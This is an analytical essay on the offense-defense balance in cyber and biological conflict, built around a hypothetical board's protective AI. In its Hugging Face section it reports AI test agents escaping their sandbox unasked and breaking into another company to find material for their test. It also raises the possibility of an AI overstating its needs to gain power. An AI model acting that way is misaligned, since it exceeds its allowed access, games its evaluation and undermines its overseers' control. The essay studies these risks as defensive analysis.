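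The defender with 5 units is safe against an army of any size, because there is no room for extra attackers. Under the ratio formula, the power a defender needs always rises with the rival's strength, but here it stops rising. This result depends on the model's assumptions, including that the points are identical and that no reinforcements arrive during the battle. Garfinkel and Dafoe relaxed several of these assumptions and the basic pattern held. A much more detailed model by Stephen Biddle and colleagues, with several dozen parameters, predicts the same rise and fall.

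The Normandy landings of 1944 illustrate the mechanism. The Allies ran a long deception campaign that made the German army guard many possible landing sites, then concentrated their own troops on five beaches. They still took heavy casualties, and they could not usefully have concentrated much further, since Sword Beach was already seriously congested. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that if both sides had had far more troops, the Germans could have comfortably defended every plausible site. With far fewer, the Allies might not have landed enough men to achieve anything.

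Their other model concerns zero-days, which are software flaws that the defender doesn't know about. Both sides search the same software. If the defender finds a flaw it can patch it, so the attacker gains only from flaws that the defender has missed. Suppose the software contains 100 flaws and each side finds any given flaw with probability *p*, independently of the other. The chance that the attacker holds at least one flaw that the defender missed is

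1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *p*))<sup>100</sup>

If *p* is 0.001, the chance that the attacker holds at least one such flaw is about 9.5%, because the attacker finds hardly any flaws. The chance is 63% at *p* = 0.01 and practically 100% at *p* = 0.5, where the attacker holds 25 such flaws on average. At *p* = 0.999 it is 9.5% again, because the defender misses hardly any flaws.

The lower end of this range fits security researcher Eric Rescorla's argument that looking for flaws does little to stop attackers from acquiring zero-days, because attackers rarely rediscover the flaws that defenders find. In the model, his argument holds as long as each side finds only a small fraction of the flaws, but fails once the defender finds nearly all of them. Garfinkel and Dafoe also found that the defender does better if the two sides tend to find the same flaws, as they might if both used similar automated tools.

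So far both sides have grown together. But the board will often have to decide whether to invest more against a rival whose strength is fixed. The same model shows why a little more power can be nearly useless in that case while a lot more is enough. Suppose the rival finds each of the 100 flaws with probability one half, and each unit of effort lets the board's AI find half of the flaws it hasn't yet found.

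| Units of defensive effort | Flaws the AI finds | Chance that the rival holds a flaw the AI missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | almost 100% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 99.8% |
| 5 | 97% | 79% |
| 7 | 99.2% | 32% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 5% |

If the rival needs only one flaw to break in, tripling the effort from 1 unit to 3 barely reduces the risk, while 10 units reduce it to about 5%. A board that paid for 3 units, saw no benefit and stopped there would have wasted its money. A board that couldn't afford 7 or 10 units might do better to spend on something else, such as keeping its most important software off the network.

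### When the pattern should appear

Garfinkel and Dafoe describe four conditions that together are enough to produce the pattern:

1. **Local defense superiority.** An attack achieves almost nothing at a point that the defender covers as fully as possible.
2. **Defensive saturation.** With enough investment, the defender can cover every point fully.
3. **Gap exploitation.** At some lower level of investment, the attacker is likely to find at least one point where it has much better coverage than the defender.
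4. **Aggregative success.** The attack as a whole fails if it fails everywhere, and achieves something if it succeeds anywhere.

Garfinkel and Dafoe think missile defense lacks defensive saturation. In their example, *A* missiles attack a warship defended by *D* interceptor missiles. If each interceptor has a probability *P* of destroying its target and each surviving missile has a probability *Q* of hitting the ship, the expected number of hits is *Q* × *A* × (1 − *P*)<sup>*D*/*A*</sup>. If *P* is 70% and *Q* is 50%, ten missiles against twenty interceptors produce 0.45 hits on average, and a hundred missiles against two hundred interceptors produce 4.5. The ship could avoid this increase only by surrounding itself with a wall of interceptors that blocked every path. They doubt that it could do so, even with an unlimited supply, because the interceptors would get in one another's way and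 destroy each other.

When the attack grows tenfold to a hundred missiles, the ship can still keep the expected hits below 0.45, but it needs about four interceptors per missile, or 400, which is twenty times as many as before. Drones might behave differently, since they can hover, coordinate and take on several attackers one after another. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider it plausible but far from certain that a large enough defensive swarm could saturate the air around a target.

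Suppose the board's AI and its rivals have all doubled their spending, and attacks succeed more often than before. We would expect this in the software model before saturation, when a further large increase would solve the problem, but also in the missile case, where matching the rivals' growth never solves it. The board can't tell from recent results which case it is in, and an AI that wanted more power for other reasons could always claim to be just short of saturation. Before approving a large increase, the board should ask for evidence that the number of points to protect is limited and that the AI could cover them.

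For software, the power a defender needs depends largely on whether the supply of flaws runs out. Majumdar and Chavan prove that a defender eventually covers every attack in a finite set if each round of testing has at least some fixed chance of finding each remaining attack, every repair works, and no later update undoes a repair. With 100 flaws and a 5% chance of finding each one per round, 185 rounds are enough to be 99% sure of finding them all. Far fewer rounds are needed if each repair closes a whole family of flaws. If each round turns up one flaw at random, fixing 100 flaws individually takes 519 rounds on average, while fixing them in ten families of ten takes 29.

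If the set of possible attacks keeps growing, the defender can still block every particular attack eventually, but at any given moment some attack may remain open, and a patient rival needs only one. AI could make the set grow. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) cites researcher Andrew Lohn's conclusion that AI will probably leave defenders with more products to protect, and more complex ones, though it may also help people design products with fewer flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe's software model assumes that no new flaws appear during the contest. In practice they do, so saturation requires finding flaws faster than programmers create them.

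Their general model is also limited to one round, with no second wave of attackers and no chance for the defender to rebuild. They suspect that adding rounds would usually leave the pattern intact, but they haven't explored this in depth. In *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (2019), a shorter article for policymakers, Garfinkel and Dafoe say that attempts to forecast the balance have often failed. They are more hopeful about forecasting the effects of having more of an existing weapon or tool than the effects of new kinds of weapon, which call for tactics that armies have to discover by trial and error. AI will bring both kinds of change, and the pattern applies only to the growth in numbers.

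### Defenses that others can share

Required power is the total defense protecting the board from the rival, and the board's AI doesn't have to provide all of it. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's software model, "the defender" means everyone with an interest in patching the system. A company that fixes a flaw in an operating system protects the board along with millions of other users.

In the earlier case with *k* = 10, a rival with 10 units and a 5% limit led to a requirement of 19 units. If other people who use the same software contribute 15 units of the searching and patching, the AI has to supply only 4. Its share of the total power drops from 66% to 14%, and the board is as safe as before. But guards for the board's members, a spare data center and a stock of weapons mainly protect whoever holds them, so nobody else has much reason to contribute.

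Private defenses can also push attacks onto other people. Bono argues that attackers choose the target with the highest expected gain, so an organization that hardens its own systems diverts some attackers to others. He says everyone then spends too much trying not to be the most attractive target and too little on sharing warning signs, which would help them all. He presents this as an economic argument that goes beyond his formal model. It seems right for criminals, who can rob somebody else. But a hostile state that wants to control the board has no other target, so the board can't count on private defenses to deflect it.

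The board should therefore prefer a shared defense to a private one if both would protect it equally well. A patch also protects the board's rivals, but this matters little to the board if it doesn't want to attack them. A more serious drawback is that other users benefit whether or not they help pay, so the board may have to fund much more than its share of the work.

Whether a shared defense adds to the AI's own power depends on who controls the defense after its release. If the AI publishes a patch that others can inspect and install, it gains little influence over them. If it runs a service that updates everyone's computers automatically, it has privileged access to all of them, and so does anyone who takes over the AI.

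## Cyber conflict

A software patch protects a computer only after someone installs it, and attackers can do a lot of damage before then. Much of cyber conflict is a race through five steps: someone finds a flaw in a piece of software, an attacker works out how to exploit it to make the software do something its owner never intended, a defender detects the flaw or the break-in, the software's maker writes a patch, and users install it. The order can vary. If the maker finds the flaw first, the patch may be ready before any attack. If an attacker finds it first, the defender may learn about the flaw only by investigating a break-in.

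### The patching race

Attackers gain a great deal from delays in the last step. Once a maker releases a patch, attackers can study it to learn what it repairs, then attack users who haven't installed it. The table gives an invented example of how long the board stays exposed after the patch's release.

| Time the board takes to install | Exposure if attackers need 3 days | Exposure if attackers need 3 hours |
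|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 27 days | 29.9 days |
| 3 days | none | 2.9 days |
| 2 hours | none | none |

Faster attackers make a large difference to a board that takes three days, which used to be quick enough, but little difference to one that takes a month, which was already exposed for most of that time. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on cyber defense, now tells organizations to deal with flaws "within hours, not days", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

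The advice to patch software is hard to follow. An update may break another program or force a hospital to restart a machine it is using. Some equipment is too old to patch, and in a large organization nobody may know who is responsible for a particular server.

Attackers also need only one gap. Suppose the board has 1,000 machines and a 99.5% chance of patching each one in time. If the failures are independent, there is a 99% chance that at least one machine is left unpatched. To have a 95% chance of leaving no gap, the board's AI could miss only about one machine in 20,000.

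Defenders have advantages at the earlier steps. A software maker has the source code, the human-readable instructions from which it builds the program, while an attacker may have only the finished product. This advantage is smaller for open-source software, whose code everybody can read. The maker can also test the program for months before releasing it, whereas an attacker who tests a live system risks setting off an alarm.

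The maker can also remove whole classes of flaws. Many serious flaws come from programs that read or write parts of a computer's memory they shouldn't. Memory-safe programming languages automatically prevent most of these errors, so even a skilled attacker has few to find. Formal verification goes further by proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. Researchers completed such a proof in 2009 for seL4, the small core of an operating system. But seL4 has fewer than 10,000 lines of code, and a proof doesn't protect against dangers the specification overlooks. Rewriting old software in a safer language is also slow and expensive, so the board would still run a lot of flawed code for years.

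### Skill and goals

In *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017), Rebecca Slayton, a scholar of technology and security, argued that sweeping claims about whether cyberspace favors attack are misguided. She assessed the balance between two particular opponents by comparing an operation's value to each side with its costs. In her view, those costs depend mainly on how well an organization can create and manage complicated technology. She argued that attackers have done well mostly because defenders manage their systems poorly and attackers usually pursue simpler goals.

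Slayton's main case was Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium-enrichment plant. Its goal was complex because it had to produce a precise physical effect inside a particular facility, and she concluded that the operation very likely cost the attackers much more than it cost the defenders. She also thought that each side valued success at about a hundred times what it spent, so the attackers probably didn't care much that they had spent more. This suggests that a rival would find it harder to make the board's AI misbehave in a chosen way than to knock it offline, but a hostile state might well pay for the harder attack.

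Recent British figures fit her point about management. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* reports the NCSC's finding that 88% of incidents at large organizations began in one of four familiar ways. Attackers exploited public-facing applications, sent phishing messages, misused valid accounts or exploited remote-access services. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, blamed years of postponed maintenance and a failure to put basic protections in place.

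AI could change both halves of Slayton's argument. It makes technical skill easier to acquire for attackers who never had much of it, and it could do the same for defenders. But an AI can't fix poor management just by knowing what to do. If a department refuses to take an old server offline, the AI needs either the authority to overrule the department or a board that will do so. The NCSC expects a divide between systems that keep pace with AI-enabled threats and a large proportion that don't. In that case, two organizations with the same AI could face very different offense-defense balances.

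### Evidence on AI attackers

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

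The simulation had no active defenders and few of the defensive tools that real networks often have, and actions that would have set off an alarm carried no penalty. It therefore tested whether an AI can break into a network that no one is actively defending. An attacker may need only one gap to get into a defended network, but it has to avoid being caught at every step after that. If a defender had a 5% chance of noticing and stopping the intruder at each step, the intruder would get through all 32 steps only 19% of the time, even if it never made a technical mistake. With a 10% chance at each step, it would succeed about 3% of the time.

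AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 for the earlier version. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also finished 3 of 10. The rise from 3 to 6 is weak evidence by itself, because if the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, chance alone would give the newer one at least this large a lead in nearly one comparison in five. But the newer version also completed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which the earlier version had failed to complete.

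AISI also tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the tasks take human experts. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had lowered the estimate to 4.7 months, and both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. The estimates for the newest models are uncertain because only six tasks in the set take an expert eight hours or more, and these models solved nearly all of them.

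The most important newer result is from December 2026, when AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had taken over a simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. AISI built the network with SpecterOps, a security company, and the NCSC reviewed its design. The models were given the goal of gaining administrative control of the network's research systems and worked out the rest themselves. Constantin (2026) gives the results in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

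| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, while the network had taken five months to design, build and secure. If those five months cost $500,000 (an invented figure), the ratio-for-success at the median cost of $168 is nearly 3,000. A ratio of 1 means equal spending, so this would be an extremely easy attack. But the $168 covers only the use of the model, which OpenAI spent far more to develop. A rival that has to build its own model would have a much lower ratio than one that can rent or steal one.

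The defense was also weaker than it sounds. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) lists AISI's caveats. The machines ran automated protection, but no person or AI responded to the intrusion. AISI had switched off one set of Windows protections because it didn't work well in the simulation, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. OpenAI's safeguards against misuse were also off. But AISI thought better tools, bigger budgets or a human guiding the model could improve the models' results.

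Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, cautioned that the test doesn't prove AI can reliably compromise any well-defended organization, or that a model could evade a capable security team. He still thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks without human help. The simulated network may have been more secure than many real ones. Haigh also expects freely downloadable models to have similar abilities during 2027, so the board couldn't count on rivals lacking them.

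Reports from real networks suggest the same thing, though they are harder to interpret. The NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Some of the increase could be because victims have become better at recognizing AI or more willing to report it.

Together, these tests give good evidence that current AI can cheaply defeat defenses that nobody is actively watching, but much less evidence about what happens when a competent defender responds to the attack.

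### Evidence on AI defenders

AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, written with the NCSC, identifies three defensive uses for AI: making systems harder to break into, detecting and investigating threats, and automating the response. The best measurements concern the first use.

The US defense research agency DARPA ran a two-year contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, for systems that find and repair software flaws automatically. For the final, which ended in August 2025, the organizers planted 70 flaws. The seven teams' systems found 54 of them (77%) and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Cyber Challenge Winners Revealed in DARPA's $4M Cybersecurity Showdown* puts the cost at $152 per fix. In the semifinal a year earlier, teams had found only 37% of the known flaws.

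A $152 patch is very cheap, and it costs about as much as GPT-6.2 Astra's median attack. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because an attack on a whole network may use several flaws, while one patch can protect millions of users. But they suggest that the price of AI labor isn't what holds defenders back.

However, the systems failed to repair 27 of the 70 flaws, or 39%. A rival with just a 10% chance of finding each remaining flaw would have a 94% chance of finding at least one. Before any repairs, that chance would have been 99.9%, so the repairs barely help, as in the earlier model of software flaws. The contest's planted flaws may also have been easier or harder to find than natural ones. The contest is more than a year old, and current systems would probably do considerably better, but so would current attackers.

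In 2026 AI has found flaws on a much larger scale. New Zealand's NCSC, in *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, credited Mythos Preview with finding thousands of serious vulnerabilities. This count doesn't measure how much safer software has become, because someone still has to confirm each flaw, write a repair that doesn't break anything and get users to install it. If AI finds flaws ten times as fast but the volunteers who maintain the software work no faster, the main result is a long list of unrepaired flaws that would be very useful to an attacker. Judging whether defenders are winning requires knowing what share of the flaws developers repaired and what share of machines received the repairs.

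Defenders can more easily fix the flaws they find when they run the system themselves. AISI spent two weeks using several advanced models to look for security flaws in a test copy of its own research platform. Its staff found and fixed several real problems, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. They could give the models access to the platform and had the authority to fix it, advantages that an outside attacker lacks. This was a small trial by an institution with unusually skilled staff, so its results are probably near the favorable end of what defenders can expect.

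Evidence on detection and response is thinner. SecurityBrief reports that Simbian, a security vendor, tested current models on records of real activity and found that they fell well short as stand-alone defenders. A vendor has an obvious interest in showing that models need its product. Artificial tests can also overstate or understate a model's ability, which DSIT and NCSC's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026) gives as a reason to try advanced models in the British government's actual cyber defenses.

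Attackers and defenders may end up with comparable tools for finding flaws. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defense think tank, suggests that the advantage would then move to areas where people still add something beyond AI, such as niche skills, operations that combine hacking with physical action, and insider threats. Insider threats should worry the board most, because an engineer with a valid password doesn't need to find a flaw.

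### The Hugging Face intrusion

An accident in July 2026 tested two companies' real defenses. OpenAI was measuring the hacking skills of several models inside a closed environment. Although nobody at OpenAI had told them to, AI agents running on these models got out onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, apparently looking for material that would help them solve their test.

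Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion. The agents broke into its systems between Saturday, July 11, and Monday, July 13, according to OpenAI's technical report. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), posted on Thursday, July 16, says the company detected the intrusion earlier that week. Its monitoring system used a language model to separate real signs of trouble from routine activity, and a combination of those signs revealed the break-in. By then the agents had spread through several groups of machines and collected credentials.

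Hugging Face stopped the agents with fairly ordinary measures. It closed the flaws that had let them in, removed them from its systems, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It didn't need to counterattack, and at that point it didn't know who the attacker was. Afterwards it improved its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had delayed its response.

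Hugging Face also used AI to investigate the attack, working through more than 17,000 recorded events left by the agents in hours, when this would normally take days. The commercial models it tried first refused to help because their safeguards didn't distinguish investigating an attack from planning one, so the company switched to a freely available model on its own machines. A protective AI could face the same problem if it depended on another company's model in an emergency.

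OpenAI did worse, although the agents were running on its own computers. A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27. Staff traced the activity to a cyber test but advised that there was no need to stop it. A second alert followed on July 5, after the agents' activity had knocked an internal service offline. This time staff found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the service. Staff took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weak points they knew of. The tests resumed on July 7, and the next day agents got out through a different, previously unknown flaw in the same service.

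OpenAI next noticed suspicious activity on July 19, eight days after the break-in at Hugging Face began. It realized its agents were responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so (Willison, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, 2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the earlier alerts as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI acknowledges that, with hindsight, some of them could have triggered an earlier response.

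Slayton's emphasis on organization fits this case well. OpenAI had skilled staff, full access to the environment and working alarms, but the people in charge of incident response didn't understand the agents' messages to one another. The July repairs also show the weakness of fixing flaws one at a time. OpenAI repaired the flaw it had found but kept a complicated service within the agents' reach, and the agents found another way through.

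One incident can't establish the offense-defense balance, and some of the evidence comes from the companies involved. OpenAI commissioned an independent analysis from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations, but asked them to look only at July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The account of the June alert is therefore OpenAI's own. Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had tampered with its public models, but they seem to have had no reason to do so. A rival that wanted to plant something harmful might have used the same access to do it, and one that cared about secrecy might have been harder to detect.

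### What the board's AI would need

In cyber conflict, the board's AI mainly needs broad access to the systems it guards. It has to know which machines exist, read their source code and activity records, install patches, replace credentials and disconnect any machine an intruder has taken over. It also needs spare machines to restore services after an attack and enough computing power to keep searching for flaws. Above all, it has to be fast, and somebody has to give it the authority to act before an emergency begins, not during one.

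The AI needs much less attacking power. It has to be good at finding and exploiting flaws, because it must test the board's systems as a rival would, but it can practice on the board's own machines, without a foothold in anyone else's network. It also doesn't need a secret stock of flaws to use against rivals. If the board uses the same software as its rivals, keeping a flaw secret leaves the board exposed too. Being able to disrupt a rival's computers might occasionally stop an attack sooner, but Hugging Face managed without it.

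How much access a protective AI needs depends partly on what the organization's board decides. The NCSC advises organizations to take systems off the internet if they don't need to be there, and to retire equipment that nobody can patch or monitor. A board that did this would have fewer machines to protect, and its AI could protect them with less access and less computing power.

This access is a form of power, as with the automatic update service mentioned earlier. An AI that can revoke an intruder's credentials can also lock out the board, and so can anyone who takes control of the AI. For example, OpenAI's agents escaped through a service that OpenAI had set up partly to reduce their direct contact with the outside world. Many of OpenAI's test environments shared the service, which made it an attractive target.

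The board could divide the authority. For example, it might let the AI disconnect a machine for six hours, which is easy to reverse, but require a separate security team to approve any software change. Waiting for approval would give attackers more time. If attackers need three hours to exploit a newly patched flaw and the team takes a day to approve the patch, the board is exposed for at least 21 hours, unless it can do without the affected machines in the meantime. Reviewers on duty around the clock could cut the delay to minutes. In twenty minutes, though, a reviewer can check where an AI-written patch came from and run some tests, but probably can't establish that it is harmless.

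## Biological conflict

Many writers consider biology the domain most favorable to attack, partly because nobody can send a repair to millions of human bodies in an afternoon, as a software maker can to computers. In *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, otto.barten and Martin (2025) rate biology "strongly offense dominant" and cyber conflict only moderately so. They call their ratings speculative and offer no measurements.

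A contagious pathogen multiplies and travels by itself, so an attacker can infect more people without spending more, while protecting more people does require more spending. Suppose, for illustration, that cases double every three days. After 100 days and 33 doublings, one case would become more than eight billion if the pathogen didn't run out of people to infect. The biologist Kevin Esvelt notes in *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022) that the United States and the G7 aim to have a vaccine 100 days after scientists sequence a new virus. He adds that the omicron variant of the Covid-19 virus had infected a quarter of Americans and up to half of Europeans within 100 days of being sequenced.

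The number of people able to attack also tends to grow. Esvelt cites research finding that undergraduates can typically reproduce a biotechnology advance from the best laboratories after five years, and high school students after 12 or 13. He estimated in 2022 that perhaps 30,000 people had the skills to assemble a virus from published instructions. They did not know which virus to build, because nobody had yet credibly identified one likely to cause a new pandemic.

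The difficulty of the attack still depends on the attacker's goal. Esvelt thinks pandemics have almost no military use for powerful states, because they spread slowly and strike everyone. A hostile state that wants to take over the board would probably choose another method. Esvelt worries most about people who want mass death for its own sake, since threats of retaliation would not deter them. A rival AI might not be deterred either, since it has no body to infect. A rival that only wants to poison the board's members doesn't need a contagious agent, and against that attack, guards and careful control of food matter more than anything described below.

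### The transmission threshold

Epidemiologists write *R*<sub>0</sub> for the average number of people each case infects when nobody is immune and nobody takes precautions. If protective measures cut transmission by a fraction *c*, each case infects *R*<sub>0</sub>(1 − *c*) others. The outbreak shrinks when this number is below 1, which requires

*c* > 1 − 1/*R*<sub>0</sub>

If each case would infect six others, measures that cut transmission by more than 83% end the spread.

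| People each case would infect | Cut needed to end the spread |
|---|---|
| 2 | more than 50% |
| 3 | more than 67% |
| 6 | more than 83% |
| 15 | more than 93% |

Near the threshold, a small difference in how much transmission is cut can determine whether an outbreak grows or shrinks. With *R*<sub>0</sub> at 6, an 80% cut leaves each case infecting 1.2 others, so after ten rounds of infection there are six times as many new cases per round as at the start. An 85% cut leaves each case infecting 0.9 others, and after ten rounds new cases per round have fallen to about a third of their starting number.

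Several partial measures can together stop an outbreak from growing. Suppose each case would otherwise infect six others. If respirators reduce transmission by 60%, cleaner air halves what remains, and isolating the sick removes 30% of the rest, transmission falls by 86% and each case infects 0.84 others. But the measures have to reach nearly everyone. Equipment that blocks 95% of infections but covers only 80% of exposures cuts transmission by 76%, so each case still infects 1.44 others.

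Above the threshold, an outbreak dies out no matter who released the pathogen or how much they spent. Similarly, a larger attacking army gains nothing at the border that a defender can fill with troops. A rival could still release the pathogen more often, infecting some people each time, or look for a more contagious pathogen, which would raise the threshold.

The speed of the response determines how many people are infected before the outbreak ends. In the example where each case infects 0.84 others, every 1,000 current cases lead to about 5,250 more. If the authorities notice the outbreak two rounds of infection later, while each case is still infecting six others, they start with 36 times as many cases, so 36 times as many people are infected by the end.

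Closing schools and workplaces can also cut transmission, but an 83% cut made this way would stop most of the economy. *Joint economic and epidemiological modelling of alternative pandemic response strategies* (2025) compares suppressing an epidemic with slowing it. When each infection is costly, suppression is the cheapest strategy if *R*<sub>0</sub> is fairly low, because a modest reduction in activity is enough. Slowing the epidemic tends to be cheaper when infections cost little. So for a severe and very contagious pathogen, equipment and clean air would have to provide most of the cut in transmission.

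### Defenses by the stage at which they act

Some defenses act before a release and others months after it. Esvelt gives these costs and delivery times.

| Defense | Cost, as of 2022 | When it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Screening of DNA orders | free to DNA makers, if a foundation runs the service | before anyone makes the pathogen |
| Sequencing of wastewater | under $1 billion a year for all 328 US ports of entry; tens of millions for a basic global network | once a growing signal is detectable |
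| Respirators for essential workers | under $300 per person | within days, if already stockpiled |
| Far-UVC lamps | $10,000–20,000 a year per 100 square meters | continuously, once installed |
| Vaccines | no comparable figure | after 100 days, under official plans |

Laboratories order custom-made DNA from commercial suppliers, which can screen each order against a list of dangerous sequences and may also check the customer. In 2022 screening was voluntary, and the industry group whose members screened their orders supplied about 80% of the market. Esvelt claims that secure screening of every order could reduce unauthorized access more than a hundredfold. He co-founded an organization that provides such screening, so an independent estimate would be useful. The United States has since imposed rules on ordering synthetic DNA, which drew "tempered praise" from biosecurity experts, according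 to a *Science* report listed in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*.

A laboratory can detect a pathogen by sequencing all the genetic material in wastewater from airports and aircraft, then looking for fragments whose numbers are growing exponentially. This doesn't require knowing in advance which pathogen to look for, so it could reveal one that spreads for months before anyone feels ill. Once scientists know the sequence, they can use more sensitive tests to map how far the pathogen has spread. AI can help to recognize pathogens in the data, but *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) lists weaknesses including unrepresentative samples, incomplete reference databases, sequencing errors and uneven coverage. An outbreak could start in a country that doesn't sample its wastewater.

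**Protective equipment.** Esvelt wants respirators that blow filtered air into a mask and are comfortable enough that people will wear them all day. In 2022, no manufacturer had developed a cost-effective model that met his standard. By his estimate, someone in a small room with a measles patient might encounter as many as 10,000 infectious units, and a good powered respirator in perfect condition would reduce this to between one and six. He counts about 10% of Americans as workers who keep food, water, power, policing, healthcare and critical manufacturing going, though his stockpile would cover a seventh of the population. For an invented country of 50 million, $300 per person comes to $2.1 billion if it means each worker covered by the stockpile, or $15 billion if it means each inhabitant.

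Ventilation and filtration remove pathogens from indoor air without requiring anyone to change their behavior. Aircraft replace their cabin air more than 20 times an hour, but matching this in ordinary buildings is expensive and often noisy. An alternative is far-UVC light (roughly 200 to 230 nanometers), which kills microbes in the air and on surfaces but does not penetrate the outermost layer of human skin or eyes. Esvelt considered it exceptionally safe on the evidence so far, though he wanted many more safety studies. He noted that nobody had tested how much it reduces transmission in human populations, and he thought that lamps alone would probably fail against a pathogen as contagious as measles.

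At Esvelt's prices, lamps for the board's 2,000 square meters of offices would cost $200,000 to $400,000 a year. If the invented country has 10 square meters of shared indoor space per person, lamps for all that space would cost $50 billion to $100 billion a year. The board could easily afford to protect its own building, but protecting the country would require much cheaper lamps. Esvelt hoped for LEDs, but their efficiency at these wavelengths would have to improve at least fiftyfold to compete.

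Scientists can now design a vaccine within a day of sequencing a virus, but testing, manufacturing and distributing it take months. For some viruses, such as HIV, nobody has found a vaccine that works. AI might shorten the research, which is one purpose of Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab. The lab has £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. Faster research would help less with distribution, so a country still needs protective equipment and clean air to get through the first months of an outbreak.

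### Mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* about a threat that could defeat most of these defenses. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but living things build their proteins and DNA almost entirely from one form. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form. The scientists feared that immune systems, which recognize intruders largely by the shape of their molecules, would often fail to notice it, and that the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check would probably fail to control it. They urged researchers not to create such organisms unless strong evidence emerged that they would be safe.

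The transmission threshold gives little reassurance about mirror bacteria, because it concerns only spread from person to person. If these bacteria could live in soil and water, people would keep catching them from their surroundings even after person-to-person spread had stopped. Clean air and respirators would still help, and some drugs might work, but filters could not protect crops and wild animals.

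Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, and in 2024 the scientists thought it would take at least another decade. They were uncertain whether one could thrive outside a laboratory, and the most direct way to find out would be to make one, which would create the danger. Prevention is therefore the main defense, and it is easier now than it will be later because very few laboratories could attempt the work. At meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025, scientists discussed which research to restrict, since individual mirror-image molecules can't reproduce and may be useful as medicines.

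### How much AI helps an attacker

The best public evidence on novices comes from a randomized trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Earlier trials were very small, some with only 8 to 10 participants, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026). Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to complete tasks that together model how someone would make a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the best language models of mid-2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions.

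Four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, a difference well within the range of chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks and usually got further through the steps. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in an analysis they designed after seeing the results, and estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task about 1.4-fold. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI lowered the success rate, to 2.62.

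The trial is weak evidence that AI provides no help. Hong and colleagues expected far more people to succeed, about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting one that tripled them. The trial also did not test obtaining materials or setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do.

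Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that manual skills were a large obstacle. Homeland Security Newswire reports that researchers at SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, and RAND, a policy research institute, studied the participants' transcripts and found that the models also frequently gave incorrect advice. Better models would do this less often, so the result is a poor guide to what models released since then can do.

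Developers' own findings about newer models are more worrying. OpenAI treats all three GPT-5.6 models as having High capability in biological and chemical risk (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026). Anthropic uses two thresholds. A model reaches the lower one if people with only basic technical knowledge could get substantial help from it in making chemical or biological weapons that already exist. The higher one concerns new weapons. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not reach the higher threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

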